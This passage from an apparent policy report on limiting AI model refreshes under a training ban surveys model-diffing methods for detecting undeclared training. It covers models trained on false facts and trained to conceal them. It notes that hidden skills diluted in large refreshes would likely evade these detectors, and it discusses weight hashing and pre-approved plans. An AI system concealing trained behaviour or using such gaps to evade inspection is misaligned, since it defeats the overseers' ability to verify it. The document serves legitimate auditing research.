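Next they converted δ into the words it most resembled. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with food. They also added δ to the new model's vectors to exaggerate what the training had taught.

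They tried this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each trained for a narrow purpose. An AI agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, an agent that could ask 50 questions identified it in 39%.

The method's successes may not carry over to a refresh. When Minder and colleagues mixed the single-subject training text with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the subject on average. Broad post-training left little or no trace. The traces seem to come from training on many documents that all share one subject, whereas a web crawl covers many subjects.

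Kocher and colleagues instead compared the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. For a token v after some text x, they calculated

Δᵥ(x) = new score − old score

They listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most at each point in the text, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. This worked better than comparing internal vectors at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as special text. It also found words related to at least a third of 52 false beliefs in a model with 70 billion weights, although the model had extra training to conceal them.

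This method would suit an inspector because it needs only the scores, so the developer could keep the weights secret. But the results depend on the text used. Mathematics problems revealed a false belief about how to write probabilities, and Spanish or multilingual text revealed one about colours. An inspector looking for hidden training in programming would need to use text with a lot of code.

The weights themselves can also be informative. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted the old weight matrices from the new ones and broke each difference into simple components:

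W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The components with the largest σ represent the biggest changes, and their u vectors show what those changes add to the model's internal state. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for text that strongly activated the main components in released versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found signs of training priorities that they believe nobody had documented, including mathematical problem solving and emoji use. For OLMo, they could check their findings against the public training data.

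This result is the most encouraging for an inspector because the models were ordinary releases, not built for an experiment. If a developer added a lot of mathematics training to a refresh, comparing the weights might well reveal it. But mathematics training makes up a large share of post-training, and a small amount mixed into web text would be harder to find.

Other researchers train a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of internal patterns for two or more models. An inspector could use it to look for patterns that appear in only one model or whose effect has changed. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the method to concentrate on differences between models and found the patterns responsible for new behaviour in ten narrowly trained models, some trained on invented facts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares saved copies from a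 single pretraining run, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes how to follow patterns through a series of trained models. Both situations are closer to a refresh than narrow training is.

Even together, these methods are not a reliable way to detect undeclared changes. If a developer hid 10 million tokens of reasoning examples in a refresh of 6 billion, there would be about 600 tokens of other text for each token of reasoning, compared with at most two in the mixtures described above. The refresh would also produce thousands of legitimate differences, such as new names and events, and nobody appears to have tested whether these methods can detect a hidden skill among them. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods that compare weights, internal vectors and outputs on the same models. They found that each method failed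 in some cases and noted that no detector can be complete.

An inspector could still use a suspicious difference as a reason to test a particular skill or demand the training records, but finding no such difference should carry much less weight.

An inspection also covers only the version inspected. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in a developer's compliance documents may not be the one its customers receive. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compares answers that commercial models gave a year apart and finds that the model behind an unchanged name had changed, though the answers could not show why. An inspector could record a hash of the approved weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did. The developer would then have to prove that the running model matched the code.

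### Plans approved in advance

A plan can combine the other kinds of limit. The developer would state which sources the refresh will use, how the training will work, how much computation the training needs and which test results would make the refresh unacceptable. MIRI's draft and the FDA's rules for medical devices both use advance approval.

For the library, the plan might cover the documentation and upgrade guides of the 500 most widely used packages. It could let scores rise on problems that use new releases and require all other scores to stay within one point of the original model's. If the only good explanation of the new order of calls was in a programmer's blog post, the developer would need to amend the plan or leave the post out. An urgent update, such as a warning that a function has a security flaw, might also have to wait for an amendment.

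Fixing the tests in advance also prevents a developer from trying repeatedly and submitting the best result. If a developer whose model had a true gain of 0.9 points took the one-point equivalence test ten times, with new questions each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 60%, compared with about 9% for a single attempt. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report every one.

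It also has to be very precise. Singh fixed the rules for the audit of compressed models before calculating any results, but the rules turned out to be ambiguous, especially about which margin to apply. As the interpretation changed, the number of claims that rested on too few questions went from 1 to 5, then to 4, then back to 1. Singh was a careful researcher with no commercial interest in the answer, but a company that wanted its refresh approved would look for the most favourable reading.

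A plan can't prevent gains that nobody expected. Permitted pages might teach the model a skill that no test covers, even if the developer follows the plan exactly. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether approval still holds if someone discovers the gain six months later.

### Leaving the weights fixed

A rule that forbids any change to the weights is the easiest to check, because an inspector only needs to confirm that their hash has not changed.

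A system can gain abilities even if its model's weights stay fixed. The database it searches can contain worked solutions and programs as well as news, and a better prompt or tool can make the same model more useful. But anyone who runs the model can already make these gains, and a ban on training wouldn't prevent that.

Dai and colleagues tested how well retrieval makes up for old training. Without retrieved articles, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% at the start of 2020 to 50.7% at the end of 2024 on true/false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. They then used a simple keyword search to find five articles for each question and put up to 512 words of each into the prompt. Recent articles improved the results, but accuracy still declined over time. When the available articles ended before Llama-3-8B's own cutoff, they sometimes made it less accurate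 than it was with no articles.

This experiment understates what retrieval can do for facts, because the search could only return articles from before the day of the event. A real user asking who won an election would get articles from after it. The test with the right article is a better guide to that case, and accuracy on it was around 90%, despite the decline for later events.

Dai and colleagues think the models understood recent articles less well because their internal representations had become outdated. They conclude that continual pretraining is still necessary for forecasting. Öncel and colleagues provide some indirect support, since their refreshed models' advantage grew as the questions became more recent. But later questions may also have been harder to answer from their articles. A direct test would be to give an original and a refreshed model the same articles and check whether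 the refreshed one does better.

The models in the retrieval study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones can search several times, open whole pages and check one source against another, so they would probably do better. It is unclear how much of the decline would remain.

For the library, retrieval could supply the release notes, the documentation and complete examples. Putting the full documentation in the prompt helped even the weak models that Ashik and colleagues tested. A model may still fail to look things up when it needs to, but a programming tool could solve this by reading the library versions listed in the user's project and fetching the right documentation automatically.

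There is a strong case, then, for a ban with no exemption. Every exemption based on training requires a regulator to judge text, methods or test results, and gives developers a way to disguise a stronger model as a refresh. If retrieval supplies most of what users want from a newer model, the public loses little by going without refreshes, and inspectors avoid nearly all of this work. Retrieval also makes false reports easier to correct, because a document can be deleted from a database much more easily than a belief can be removed from a model's weights.

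The reply is that retrieval works best when the user asks about a specific fact. Ordinary search helped little with Li and Goyal's questions, which didn't name the subject that had changed. An adviser who has to look up each development separately will miss connections that someone who has followed the news would notice. Each time a model reads a document in a prompt, it also uses about a third of the computation needed to train on it once. A document that the model needs every day therefore soon takes more computation to look up than to learn, unless the system can reuse its earlier work. Some users, such as those with private or offline systems, can't rely on a web search.

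These objections grow stronger the longer a ban lasts. After a year or two, a search can supply most of what has changed. After twenty years, a model with fixed weights would encounter unfamiliar institutions, technologies and uses of words in almost every document it retrieved. A short pause could probably do without an exemption. A ban that lasts decades, as MIRI's might, would need either an exemption or some way to replace old models with new ones that are no more capable.
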